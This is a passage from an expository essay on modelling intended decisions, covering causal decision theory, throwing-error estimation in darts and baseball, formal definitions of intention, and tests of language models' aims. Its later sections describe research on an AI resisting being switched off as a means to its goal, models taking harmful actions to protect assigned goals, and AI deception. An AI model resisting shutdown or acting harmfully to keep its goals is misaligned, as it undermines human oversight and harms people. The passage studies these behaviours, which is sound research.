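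The independence fails if the hidden factor also affects what happens after the inclination has formed. Joyce considers a brain lesion that does this by causing an act directly, bypassing the person's desires, and says this possibility doesn't really fit with regarding oneself as a free agent.

### Deliberation that settles down

The lesion example comes from an objection to causal decision theory by the philosopher Andy Egan. In Joyce's version, you are aiming a gun at a despot and deciding whether to shoot. Hitting him is worth 10 units, missing is worth −30, and doing nothing is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

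Before you learn anything about your inclinations, your chance of having the lesion is 20%. Shooting is therefore worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 units, and causal theory seems to recommend it. Egan finds shooting irrational, because two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion.

Joyce replies that you shouldn't act on this first calculation, because his principle of Full Information requires you to act only on beliefs that include all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause. He compares acting earlier to asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one lying face down in front of you. When you notice that you favor shooting, you should think it more likely that you have the lesion, which makes shooting less attractive. Your beliefs keep adjusting until you put the chance of the lesion at 25%, at which point shooting and refraining are both worth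 0. Joyce concludes that you may then shoot, refrain or toss a coin. You will regret either act as soon as you decide on it, but he argues that this doesn't make either one irrational.

The man in Damascus reaches a similar equilibrium. If the book is 90% accurate and he thinks he is 60% likely to go to Aleppo, he must think there is a 58% chance that Death will be there (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). That makes Damascus more attractive. The two cities are equally good only when he is 50% likely to go to each.

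Decision theorists disagree about whether he must get that far. According to Armendt, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person is always in equilibrium. Armendt thinks that causal theory gives correct advice at every stage, given the beliefs held then, and that it can be rational to stop early because thinking takes time. He recommends that people who see where the reasoning is heading simply pick an option. His view is the closest to the rule that the last choice before execution counts, since neither requires the deliberation to have settled.

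Joyce's numbers also let us calculate what conditioning on the first inclination would achieve, if people without the lesion would still hit the despot when they shot against their inclination:

| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Do as first inclined | −4 |
| Always refrain | 0 |
| Always shoot | 2 |
| Do the opposite of the first inclination | 6 |

Reversing the first inclination is worth 6 units, while Joyce's equilibrium is worth 0. The values differ because Joyce assumes that noticing a preference for either act, at any stage, changes the chance of having the lesion, whereas in the table only the first inclination is evidence. Someone who first felt like refraining has about a 5% chance of having the lesion, so she should shoot. Her new wish to shoot follows from the rule, so it is no further evidence about the lesion.

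Joyce's theory seems to allow for this. He says that when preferences give no evidence about the lesion, causal theory recommends a definite act, and Full Information would require her to take her first inclination into account. The disagreement is therefore about how the lesion works. If it influences her throughout her deliberation, her growing readiness to shoot is a bad sign, and reversing her first inclination may no longer be worth 6 units.

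These accounts of deliberation require the decision-maker to assign probabilities to her own acts, which some researchers reject. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, assign no probabilities to the options, because the decision-maker is uncertain about a choice only until she has made it. Without these probabilities, the man's beliefs about Death can't swing back and forth with his plans, but the regret decision criterion also loses the information it uses. Jeffrey has a related worry about Newcomb's problem, that specifying both how well the act predicts the hidden state and how well the state predicts the act already fixes the probability of the act. In the Death in Damascus problem, 90% accuracy in both directions makes each city 50% likely before the man starts deliberating.

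### Paying for a coin toss

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a problem for models in which an undecided person's act is a matter of chance. In equilibrium, the man is perfectly undecided and believes he has a 50% chance of surviving in either city. But if Death can predict which city he will finally choose, his real chance is still 10%.

*Dicing with death* discusses a version by Arif Ahmed in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide, and Death can't predict the coin. The toss cuts the risk of death from nearly 100% to 50%. Yet if the man gives each city a 50% chance of being safe, causal decision theory rates both cities as highly as the coin before the fee, so under that theory he shouldn't pay. Ahmed considers this a counterexample to the theory.

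The model in which the book accounts for the man's own rule supports Ahmed. Men who rely on any predictable rule survive 10% of the time, compared with 50% for men who use the coin. A man who conditions on his final intention would see that carrying it out gives him a 10% chance of surviving. He can't reverse it, because the reversal would be a new final intention that the book would already account for. The coin is the only override he can apply to himself, because its result is not an output of his decision equation.

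Others take such cases as a reason to change the theory. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, by Gallow, shows that no plausible theory can satisfy Savage's Sure Thing Principle if its advice stays the same as one makes up one's mind. The principle roughly requires anyone who would prefer an act whether or not some event occurs to prefer it without knowing whether the event occurs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents problems of this type as fatal to both evidential and causal theory. It proposes functional decision theory, which evaluates the decision procedure that the predictor foresaw instead of the single act. If the man compares procedures in this way, and the book allows for his own rule, using the coin is the better procedure and is worth a small fee.

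## Darts players whose aim is hidden by throwing error

The man in Damascus always arrives in the city he sets out for, but a darts player often misses. If he tries for the 20 and hits the 5, we would ordinarily say that he meant to hit the 20. The basic definition has no separate term for slips, so the 5 has to count as what he intended in the model.

### Adding an execution step

To make room for slips, we can keep the decision equation and add an equation for execution:

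I = f(pa, u)

X = g(I, e)

I is now the target the player aims at, X is where the dart lands, and e is the error that arises after he chooses the target, such as a twitch of the wrist. If there is never any error, X equals I and the model is the same as the basic one.

The intended decision is now hidden even when nobody intervenes. In the casino example, a record of free choices was also a record of intentions. Suppose that one gambler in ten, drunk or sober, plays the wrong machine by accident. Of the people who end up playing M1, 90% intended to and win 15% of the time, while the other 10% intended to play M2 and win 45% of the time, so the floor records show an 18% win rate for M1. The subtraction used earlier gives (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.18) / 0.5 = 0.42. This is the correct win rate on M1 for people who ended up at M2, but people who intended to play M2 would win 45% of the time on M1.

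An override can now change either I or X. A coach who tells a player to aim left changes I, and the player may still miss. Somebody who pushes the dart into the board by hand changes X. Advice to a player has to be about I, because he can't choose where the dart lands.

### Two targets

Suppose a player has two targets. He aims left 80% of the time, and whichever target he aims at, 10% of his darts hit the other one. The left target gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of his darts, and the right target gets the other 26%. Out of every 100 throws, 26 land on the right, and he aimed left on 8 of those. So if a dart lands on the right, the chance that he aimed left is 8/26, or about 31%.

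An observer who sees only the hits doesn't know the 80% or the 10%. If a is the share of darts he aims left and m is his miss rate, the observer knows only that

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m = 0.74

Many pairs of a and m satisfy this equation:

| Aims left | Misses to the other side | Hits left | Chance that he aimed left, given a dart on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 74% | 31% |
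| 90% | 20% | 74% | 69% |
| 100% | 26% | 74% | 100% |

The darts on the right could all be deliberate or all be misses. A longer record wouldn't tell us which, because every row predicts the same hits.

We could settle the matter by asking him to throw 100 darts at the left target. If 90 of them hit it, m is about 10%, and the equation gives a = (0.74 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 80%. The margin of error for m is about 6 percentage points, so a could be from 76% to 85%. This assumes he throws as accurately in the test as in a match.

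### The trembling hand

Game theorists separated choices from their execution long before this. In 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed testing strategies by imagining that players' hands tremble, so that each has a small chance of making any available move by mistake. A set of strategies passes the test if each player's strategy is still a best reply when the others tremble very slightly.

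For example, suppose a shopkeeper threatens a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door, and the rival stays away. If the rival is certain to stay away, the shopkeeper loses nothing by making the threat, so neither of them has a reason to change strategy. But if the rival might open a shop by mistake, the shopkeeper would sometimes have to carry out the threat when he would do better to share the market, so the threat fails Selten's test.

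Selten's trembles, like the error e, come between the intention and the action in the model. But they are a thought experiment, and he was interested in what happens as they approach zero. A darts player's errors are real and often large, so researchers try to measure them.

### Throwing at a known target

In *A Statistician Plays Darts*, Tibshirani, Price and Taylor (2011) measured a player's throwing error by having him aim every dart at the same target. The player throws about 50 darts at the double bullseye, the small circle in the middle of the board, and enters the scores. Their program estimates his error and draws a heat map of the average score he can expect from aiming at each point on the board.

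The simplest model assumes that darts scatter around the target in a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The player writes down only his scores, which makes σ harder to estimate than if he measured where each dart landed. A score of 12, for example, could be a single 12, a double 6 or a treble 4, which are in different parts of the board. The program starts with a guess for σ. For each score, it works out the average squared distance from the center of darts that would get that score. It then uses these averages to calculate a new σ, and repeats both steps until σ stops changing.

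Tibshirani's documentation for *simpleEM* lists the scores of 100 of his own throws at the center. Fourteen hit the bullseye, counting both the inner circle and the ring around it, which together have a radius of 15.9 mm. Under the simple model, the chance of landing within a distance r of the target is 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²). Setting this to 14% gives a σ of about 29 mm. This estimate is imprecise because it uses only the number of bullseyes, and any value from about 23 to 42 mm would be plausible. The program uses every score, so it gets more information from the same throws.

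The best target depends on σ. The treble 20 is worth 60 points, the most on the board, but it lies between the 1 and the 5. According to the website The Conversation, Tibshirani recommends the treble 20 to players who are accurate to within 5 mm, the treble 19 to those accurate to within 25 mm, and a spot a little below and to the left of the center to those accurate only to within 60 mm. A poor player who aims at the treble 20 averages 10.2 points per dart, compared with 12.8 for darts that land at random.

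If players must be tested at a fixed target, ordinary games can't supply the data. As Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024) explain in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, Miller and Archibald removed this restriction in 2021 with a method that accepts throws at any targets but still requires knowing what those targets were.

In a match, players don't announce their targets. Haugh and Wang (2020), in *Play Like the Pros?*, studied throws by the top 16 professionals of the 2019 season and found that their accuracy depended on where they were aiming, since professionals practice on particular parts of the board. They therefore estimated a separate error distribution for each region. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players*, Haugh and Wang (2023) sorted the darts by target region and estimated both the center and spread of the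 scatter. We can't determine the aim exactly from the center, because a player who aims at the middle of the treble 20 and drifts 3 mm to the left produces the same scatter as one who aims 3 mm to the left and doesn't drift.

### Inferring error when the target is unknown

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2018), in *Execution Skill Estimation*, asked whether an observer can estimate a player's throwing error without knowing the targets. They note that the problem is trivial if the observer sees the intended actions, and impossible if the player aims at random. For instance, suppose a player's aim varies along a line with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and his throwing error has a standard deviation of 4 cm. If both are normally distributed and independent, his darts land with a standard deviation of 5 cm (the square root of 3² + 4²). A player with a standard deviation of 4 cm in aim and 3 cm in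 throwing error would produce the same scatter.

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera solved this problem by assuming that the player always chooses the best target for someone with his accuracy. An observer can then calculate the highest average score possible with each σ, and estimate the player's σ as the one whose maximum equals his actual average. If the left target in the two-target example is always worth more, the best strategy is to aim left every time. Under this assumption, the observer would therefore choose the last row of the table, where the player misses 26% of the time.

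Archibald and Nieves-Rivera's next method, in *Bayesian Execution Skill Estimation* (2019), used the positions of the darts instead of the scores. It starts with a list of possible values of σ, works out the best target for each, and raises the probability of the values that make the observed landing points likely. In simulations of a one-dimensional game, in which players throw at a line divided into winning and losing stretches, the new method needed roughly a hundredth as many throws as the old one. They also developed a version that lets the player choose from a list of likely targets, with a small chance that he aims somewhere else.

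In the 2024 article, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera stopped assuming good aim and estimated its quality along with the error. In their model, a player with accuracy σ chooses target t with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × V(t, σ))

V(t, σ) is the average score he would get by aiming at t. If λ is 0, he aims at random, and as λ grows, he chooses the best target more reliably. Economists use the same formula in models of quantal response, where people are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their payoff. Mistakes in choosing the target affect I, while the throwing error comes afterwards and affects X.

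For each combination of σ and λ on a grid, the computer calculates the probability of the observed landing point. It multiplies the chance that the player chose a target by the chance that a dart aimed there would land where this one did, then adds these products over all possible targets. It uses the result to update the probability of each combination, then moves on to the next throw. The individual products would also show how likely each target was on a particular throw, as in the 31% calculation.

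This can work because the value of the targets changes from throw to throw. Suppose our player hit left 74% of the time on a board where the left target is worth slightly more than the right, and he then plays on a board where its advantage is twice as large. According to the formula, doubling the advantage squares the odds that he aims left. If he aimed left 80% of the time before, his odds were 4 to 1 and are now 16 to 1, so he aims left 94% of the time. With a miss rate of 10%, he hits left 85% of the time. The other rows of the table give 89%, 79% and 74%, so the hits on the second board show which row is correct.

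The estimate depends heavily on the formula. Suppose a player never misses but responds more weakly to the change, aiming left 74% of the time on the first board and 85% on the second. He would produce the same hits, and the method would wrongly conclude that he misses 10% of the time.

### How accurate the estimates are

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested these methods on thousands of simulated players. The players threw at an ordinary dartboard whose numbers changed places before every throw, and their σ ranged from 3 to about 150 mm. Some always chose the best target, some followed the formula above, and some chose either the best target or a random one. A fourth, deceptive group tried to hide their accuracy by choosing, among targets with a certain expected score, the one farthest from the best target.

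The table shows the typical error in the estimate of σ after 1,000 throws, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| What the method uses | Best target | Follows the formula | Sometimes random | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, assuming the best aim | 4 mm | 26 mm | 20 mm | 26 mm |
| Landing points and a list of likely targets | 6 mm | 31 mm | 26 mm | 48 mm |
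| Both, with separate beliefs about aim and error | 7 mm | 26 mm | 26 mm | 19 mm |
| Both, with joint beliefs about aim and error | 5 mm | 6 mm | 7 mm | 15 mm |

All four methods work for players who aim perfectly. For other players, only the joint method is accurate, and it does nearly as well with those who sometimes aim at random as with those who follow the formula it assumes. If the simulated players' values of σ were evenly spread, always guessing the middle of the range would give an error of about 43 mm. Using the list of likely targets was therefore less accurate than this guess for deceptive players.

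In the two-target table, the hits are consistent with a miss rate of 10% and with an aim of 90%, but not with both together. The method with separate beliefs fails because it keeps one list of plausible miss rates and another of plausible aims, and does not record which pairs fit the hits.

The joint method was less successful at judging how well players aim. When a player's throwing error σ was above 100 mm, its estimates of aiming skill were very inaccurate, because the scatter of the darts hid where the player was aiming.

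The numbers on an ordinary dartboard stay in place, but the best target still changes during a game because players must finish on exactly zero with a double. In a simulated game starting from 201 points, the joint method's typical error was 2 to 6 mm for the three non-deceptive groups and 18 mm for the deceptive group.

*Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) extends these methods to players whose skill changes over time and to errors with more dimensions. Nieves-Rivera's 2025 dissertation, *Decision-making and execution skill estimation in continuous action space domains*, includes a preliminary study of how useful the estimates are in practice.

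### Players with a poor strategy

An observer who assumes that a player chooses good targets will mistake his bad choices for throwing error. In the two-target example, the player misses 10% of the time, but the method that assumes he chooses the best target estimates 26%. The method can't detect this mistake, because a player who always aims left and misses 26% of the time would have an identical record.

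Tibshirani and colleagues write that most players aim for the treble 20 regardless of their skill. A weak player who does this scores less than he could by aiming elsewhere, so a method that uses only scores will underestimate his accuracy. A method that uses landing points and a list of likely targets might work better for him, as long as the list includes the treble 20.

None of the four simulated groups contains this player. He makes the same mistake every time, and the results for deceptive players suggest that consistent mistakes are harder to handle than random ones. He may also misjudge his own accuracy. The methods assume that players know their σ, and Archibald and Nieves-Rivera acknowledge that people may not.

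The best place to aim also depends on the player's goal. The simulated players in the 201-point game try to finish in as few darts as possible, whereas a professional wants to finish before his opponent. He might therefore aim at the bullseye only when the opponent is close to winning. Haugh and Wang calculated that taking the opponent's score into account raises a top player's chance of winning a single game by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, so an observer would need a great many results to tell which goal a player has.

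### Baseball pitchers

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also applied their methods to professional baseball, where records show where each pitch went but not where the pitcher aimed. They chose 20 pitchers from the 2021 season, the ten who gave up the fewest walks per inning and the ten who gave up the most. A batter gets a walk, a free advance to first base, when he doesn't swing at four pitches that miss the strike zone, so pitchers with poor control tend to give up more walks. For each pitcher, the researchers used up to 1,000 fastballs of each type and a model of how valuable each location was against the batter.

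The joint method estimated a σ of 0.64 to 0.73 feet for the pitchers with few walks and 0.75 to 0.97 feet for those with many. It separated the groups perfectly without any information about walks. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers picked the two extremes. Also, nobody knows the pitchers' true errors.

The estimates of aiming skill are harder to interpret. The six pitchers with the highest λ all came from the group with the most walks. Wild pitchers may choose their targets more carefully, but the two-target table suggests another explanation. When the method attributes more of the scatter to error, less is left to be explained by poor aim, so if it overestimates a pitcher's error, it may also overestimate his aiming skill.

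These methods are also a poor fit for the main use of intended decisions in the earlier examples, where an intention was valuable because the actor responded to something missing from the data. Suppose a pitcher notices that the batter is favoring a sore wrist and aims at a spot that would normally be a bad choice. The model of pitch values doesn't include the wrist, so the method will treat the pitch as a miss or a poor decision and lose the information in the pitcher's choice. Catchers usually hold up a glove where they want the ball, so video of the glove might be a better guide to the pitcher's intention.

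## A gardener, and language models: the intended choice and the intended result

An intended decision is only the act that someone was about to carry out, not their reason for it. We could know exactly where a pitcher was aiming, for example, without knowing whether he wanted a strike or wanted to drive the batter back from the plate. Several researchers have also used causal models to define the purpose of an act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts with a gardener named Alice, who waters her plants and makes them grow. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. She therefore waters them with the intention of making them grow.

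This test separates aims from side effects. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it. Lawyers call this direct intent, as opposed to indirect intent, which also covers near-certain side effects.

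Means to an end count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. By the same reasoning, it intends to stop people from switching it off before it has finished.

### The definition, worked on Alice's plants

Ward and colleagues state the test in a structural causal influence model, a causal model with two special kinds of variable. A decision variable has no equation until the agent chooses one, called a policy. A utility variable measures how good the result is for the agent, who chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In the casino and clinic examples, by contrast, the decision equation was part of the model from the start and didn't have to serve any goal.

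Suppose 60% of weeks are dry and 40% are rainy, and Alice has to decide whether to water her plants before she knows whether it will rain. The plants grow if she waters them or if it rains. Growth adds 10 to her utility, and the effort of watering subtracts 1. Her expected utility is 10 − 1 = 9 if she waters and 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she doesn't.

Let π be the policy she follows and π' an alternative. We choose some variables Y and some background settings W, and hold Y in those settings at the values that π would have given it. Alice intentionally causes these values if

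E_π[U] ≤ E_π'[U, with Y held at its π-values in the settings W]

and if the inequality would fail for any smaller choice of Y or W.

If we hold nothing fixed, the inequality is false, because 9 is more than 4. If we make the plants grow in dry weeks whatever she does, not watering is worth 10, which is more than 9. If we guarantee growth only in rainy weeks, not watering is still worth 4, because the plants would have grown in those weeks anyway. So she intentionally causes growth in dry weeks but not in rainy ones. Watering also makes the path muddy, but guaranteeing a muddy path would give her no reason to stop, so the mud is a side effect.

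Some acts have several aims, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she could have only one of these. The definition handles this by letting Y contain several variables. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it is not in the smallest set that would make her keep the money, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

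Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world. An agent therefore never intends an outcome that would be the same under every policy.

The rule about smaller sets has an odd consequence. Suppose the dry weeks consist of long droughts, which make up 55% of all weeks, and short dry spells, which make up 5%. If the plants were sure to grow in droughts, not watering would be worth 9.5, more than the 9 from watering, so the smallest set leaves out the short dry spells. When one comes, Alice's watering saves the plants, yet by the definition she didn't intentionally save them, because watering takes effort and she would skip it if growth were almost guaranteed. If watering took no effort, she would intend growth in both kinds of dry week.

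### Intention and blame

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The definition uses an agent's utilities and its beliefs, expressed as probabilities over causal models. An act is intended if the agent had at least two options and no other option had a higher expected utility. The agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative would be at least as good once that variable, perhaps along with others, was fixed at the value the act would give it. Again, only the smallest such set of variables counts.

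A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent who intends to affect a variable intends to bring about only the best value that it considers possible.

Ward and colleagues object that the best value may be one that the agent can't influence. Suppose Alice's plants flower in one year out of ten, whether or not she waters them. In other years, they survive if she waters them and die otherwise. She values flowering most. By the 2018 definition, she intends to make the plants flower, which she can't control, but doesn't intend to make them survive, even though that is why she waters them. The 2024 definition gives the sensible answer in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related difficulty. They remark that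 we would say someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win, and that for hopes it may make sense to include all reasonably good outcomes.

The answer also depends on which alternative we compare the choice with. In one of the paper's examples, a man can take a job that impresses his girlfriend, an equally well-paid job that pleases his parents, or no job. He takes the first. If we compare his choice with having no job, he intends both to earn money and to impress her. If we compare it with taking the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

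Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who would study for either good grades or the job they lead to, even without the other. By their definition, she intends to get the grades but not the job, because guaranteeing the grades guarantees both. They fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. The 2024 definition seems to have the same problem. If Alice values green plants and the tomatoes that grow on them at 10 units each, guaranteeing the plants is enough to make her stop watering, but guaranteeing only the tomatoes isn't. By this definition, she doesn't intend to grow tomatoes, even though she would have watered the plants for the tomatoes alone.

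Blame is a separate calculation. It starts from how much more likely the act made a bad outcome than some alternative would have. If the alternative would have cost the agent more, this difference is multiplied by

(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number that sets how little we let cost excuse people. Suppose Alice has promised to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. They die with probability 0.6 instead of 0, and watering would have cost her 1 unit. If N is 10, her blameworthiness for their death is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

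She can be to blame without intending any harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with a runaway trolley. A bystander who diverts it from five people to one is fully blameworthy, in their technical sense, for the one death but doesn't intend it. They also allow blame and intention to be calculated with different probabilities. We may judge a careless doctor's blame by what he would have believed if he had read a drug's warnings, but his intentions depend on what he did believe.

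### Acting on what would have happened otherwise

Applying either definition requires knowing what the agent values. We can instead start from the causal graph and ask which of an act's effects the agent responds to. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) calls this teleological inference. We use causal inference to find out whether throwing a ball makes the pins fall, and teleological inference to find out whether somebody throws it in order to make them fall.

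*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) develops the idea with two copies of a causal model that share background factors. The first copy describes what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The second describes what we observe, where the agent has set one variable according to the state of the first copy. In this model, Alice waters the plants if they wouldn't grow by themselves in the first copy, so she has to know what kind of week it will be.

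The method can reveal that an agent is present. In the main example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, and neither affects the other. If the heater's status still depends on the weather in the data, somebody may be watching the temperature and adjusting the heater in response. Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 cases, and a standard statistical test found the dependence.

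By the published equations, however, their simulated agent doesn't make the room cold less often. The room is cold 25% of the time with or without the agent. Without the agent, the heater is on at random half the time. The agent turns it on if the room would otherwise be cold and off if the room would otherwise be warm, even when the room would be warm only because of the heater. Compagno and Zennaro say that they don't require agents to act optimally, and here the test detects an agent whose interventions bring no overall improvement.

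To find out which effect an agent is after, they propose changing the effects one at a time. Their simulated smoker gets both pleasure and lung damage from smoking. Removing the damage doesn't change how often he smokes, but setting the pleasure to zero lowers the rate from about 60% to zero, going by their equations. By the same equations, though, he smokes every time if the pleasure is set to a high level. Somebody who smokes for pleasure should have less reason to smoke if the pleasure comes anyway, as with Alice and her plants. So the experiment shows which effect the smoker responds to, but not whether he is trying to obtain it.

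Compagno and Zennaro object to treating intentions as variables. They argue that this reduces the agent to a mechanism, and that an arrow from an effect back to the action creates a loop. They count Ward and colleagues' approach among those with this problem, but an influence model has no loops by definition. Its utility variable is downstream of the decision, and the agent looks ahead when choosing a policy. The intended decision I doesn't create a loop either, because its inputs are causes of the act, not effects of it.

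### A decision without an aim

Alice's neighbour Carl turns on a hose in her garden on evenings when his knee aches. He does it absent-mindedly, it has no downside for him, and he doesn't care about her plants. His knee aches when the air pressure falls, which is also when rain is coming. This happens on half of all evenings.

| Chance that the plants are healthy next morning | Rain coming, knee aches | No rain, knee fine |
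|---|---|---|
| Hose on | 30%* | 90% |
| Hose off | 90% | 30%* |

An asterisk marks what Carl does if nobody interferes. The plants are healthy 30% of the time if Alice lets him do what he intends, 60% if she always keeps the hose on or always keeps it off, and 90% if she sees what he is about to do and does the opposite. Knowing his intended decision is as useful to her as knowing a gambler's was in the casino example.

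But Carl isn't trying to achieve anything. All results are worth the same to him, so the alternative is already as good as what he does, and the smallest set of outcomes we need to guarantee is the empty set. He therefore intends no result by the 2018 and 2024 definitions. He does intend the act by the 2018 definition, because no alternative would be better for him. Carl also has no aim by Compagno and Zennaro's experiment, because changing the condition of the plants wouldn't change what he does.

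However, Compagno and Zennaro's test for detecting agents would wrongly indicate that somebody was acting on the state of the plants, because the hose and the rain are related although neither causes the other. They rule out such cases by assuming that the background factors are independent, which means there are no hidden confounders. The air pressure is a hidden confounder, and without it Carl's intention would be of no use to Alice.

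Conversely, the Alice who can't foresee the weather waters every week to make the plants grow. She has a clear aim, but her intended decision is always the same, so it reveals nothing about hidden factors.

| Definition | Taken as given | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Intended decision | The decision equation and its inputs, or an interception | What the actor was about to do |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beliefs, utilities and alternative acts | Whether the act was intended, and which results |
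| Ward and colleagues, from the agent's viewpoint | Beliefs, utilities and alternative policies | Which results the agent intends, and in which settings |
| Ward and colleagues, from behaviour | A causal model that the agent shares, and the agent's responses to changes | The same, without knowing the utilities |
| Compagno and Zennaro | The true causal graph, known to the agent, with no hidden confounders | Whether an agent intervened, and which effect it responds to |

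### Testing machines for aims

Nobody can directly observe a machine's utilities and beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also gave a definition based on behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of guarantees would have changed the policy, the agent intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximizes expected utility under every possible change to its environment and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

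They acknowledge that the behavioural definition can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat counts as having intentions because it stops heating if something else keeps the room warm.

They first applied the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one program's character, the character ignored it and ran on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for running right. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was directly in front of its character, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

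Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A language model generates text one piece at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. The researchers guaranteed an outcome by adding it to the prompt, then checked whether the reply's meaning changed.

| Situation | What they added | How the reply changed |
|---|---|---|
| A user may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already on the way | From telling the user to call for help to recommending aspirin |
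| GPT-4 has the goal of making a user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stopped hinting at the fruit |
| The same | The user says "apple" | It went on hinting at bananas |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing |

According to the test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help and to say "banana", but not "apple". In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on, as expected if "monkey" was a means to its goal.

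The last row suggests that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives, which is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. A third prompt that named C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it could have helped. If GPT-4 had refused that request too, the statement about the user's knowledge could not have been the reason for the change.

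Ward and colleagues published single conversations as demonstrations and didn't count how often each reply occurred. A model's reply can change when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, so one changed reply is weak evidence of an aim.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the same test to define deception, so misleading someone by accident doesn't count. It applies the test to an algorithm's design, and treats an outcome as intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This seems to concern the designers' aims more than the program's.

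### Newer tests of language models

More recent experiments have mostly measured what models are about to do, or how hard they pursue a goal they are given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models were not fully goal-directed. It criticizes the common practice of judging goal-directedness by task performance, which ignores differences in capability. A model that fails may lack the ability or may not be using it.

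*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a kind of interception in which researchers interrupted models' reasoning at 240 points in a grid movement task and made the models act at once. At each point, they tried adding three different sentences. One stated that the model's second choice was correct, one supported its first choice, and a neutral one named no move.

The supportive sentence raised the average probability of the first choice from 0.76 to 0.99. The more confident a model already was in its first choice, the less likely the opposing sentence was to redirect it (a rank correlation of −0.42). The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Because changes could occur this often without any guarantee, a test like Alice's needs a comparison with irrelevant changes to the prompt. The exact rate would differ for other models and tasks.

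A forced move halfway through the reasoning is only a forecast of the intended decision, like the television viewers' answers early in the survey.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines the step from choice to action. A model first chooses between a harmful act and a refusal, and then carries out one of them with a software tool. The researchers either let the model choose or inserted a choice in its place. After an inserted harmful choice, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. After an inserted refusal, it did so about 3% of the time. If w is the probability that the model chooses harm, the probability of harmful action is therefore approximately

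0.98w + 0.03(1 − w)

Inserting a choice is like telling a darts player where to aim. Here the model carries out the choice very reliably, but the remaining errors matter when harmful choices are rare. If a model chose harm 5% of the time, it would act harmfully in about 8% of cases, using the unrounded rates. Around 40% of those harmful actions would follow a refusal, so inferring the choice from a harmful action would often be wrong.

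The experiment gives good evidence that the stated choice controls the action, but it doesn't by itself identify the aim. To identify the aim, researchers would have to guarantee that the model's assigned goal was safe and see whether the model then stopped choosing harm.

An experimenter can read a language model's probabilities for its next choice before overriding that choice, so there is no need to ask the model what it intends. Whether a model can report its own intentions is a separate question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) studied it in Anthropic's Claude models. In one experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added the pattern of internal activity associated with bread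 to the model's processing before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

This suggests that the model's answer depends partly on its internal state before the override, which is where one would look for a trace of the intended decision. The answer can also be wrong, since the model accepted a word it hadn't chosen. Lindsey found the strongest signs of this ability in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but stresses that it is highly unreliable. In a related experiment, these models detected an artificially added concept only about 20% of the time.

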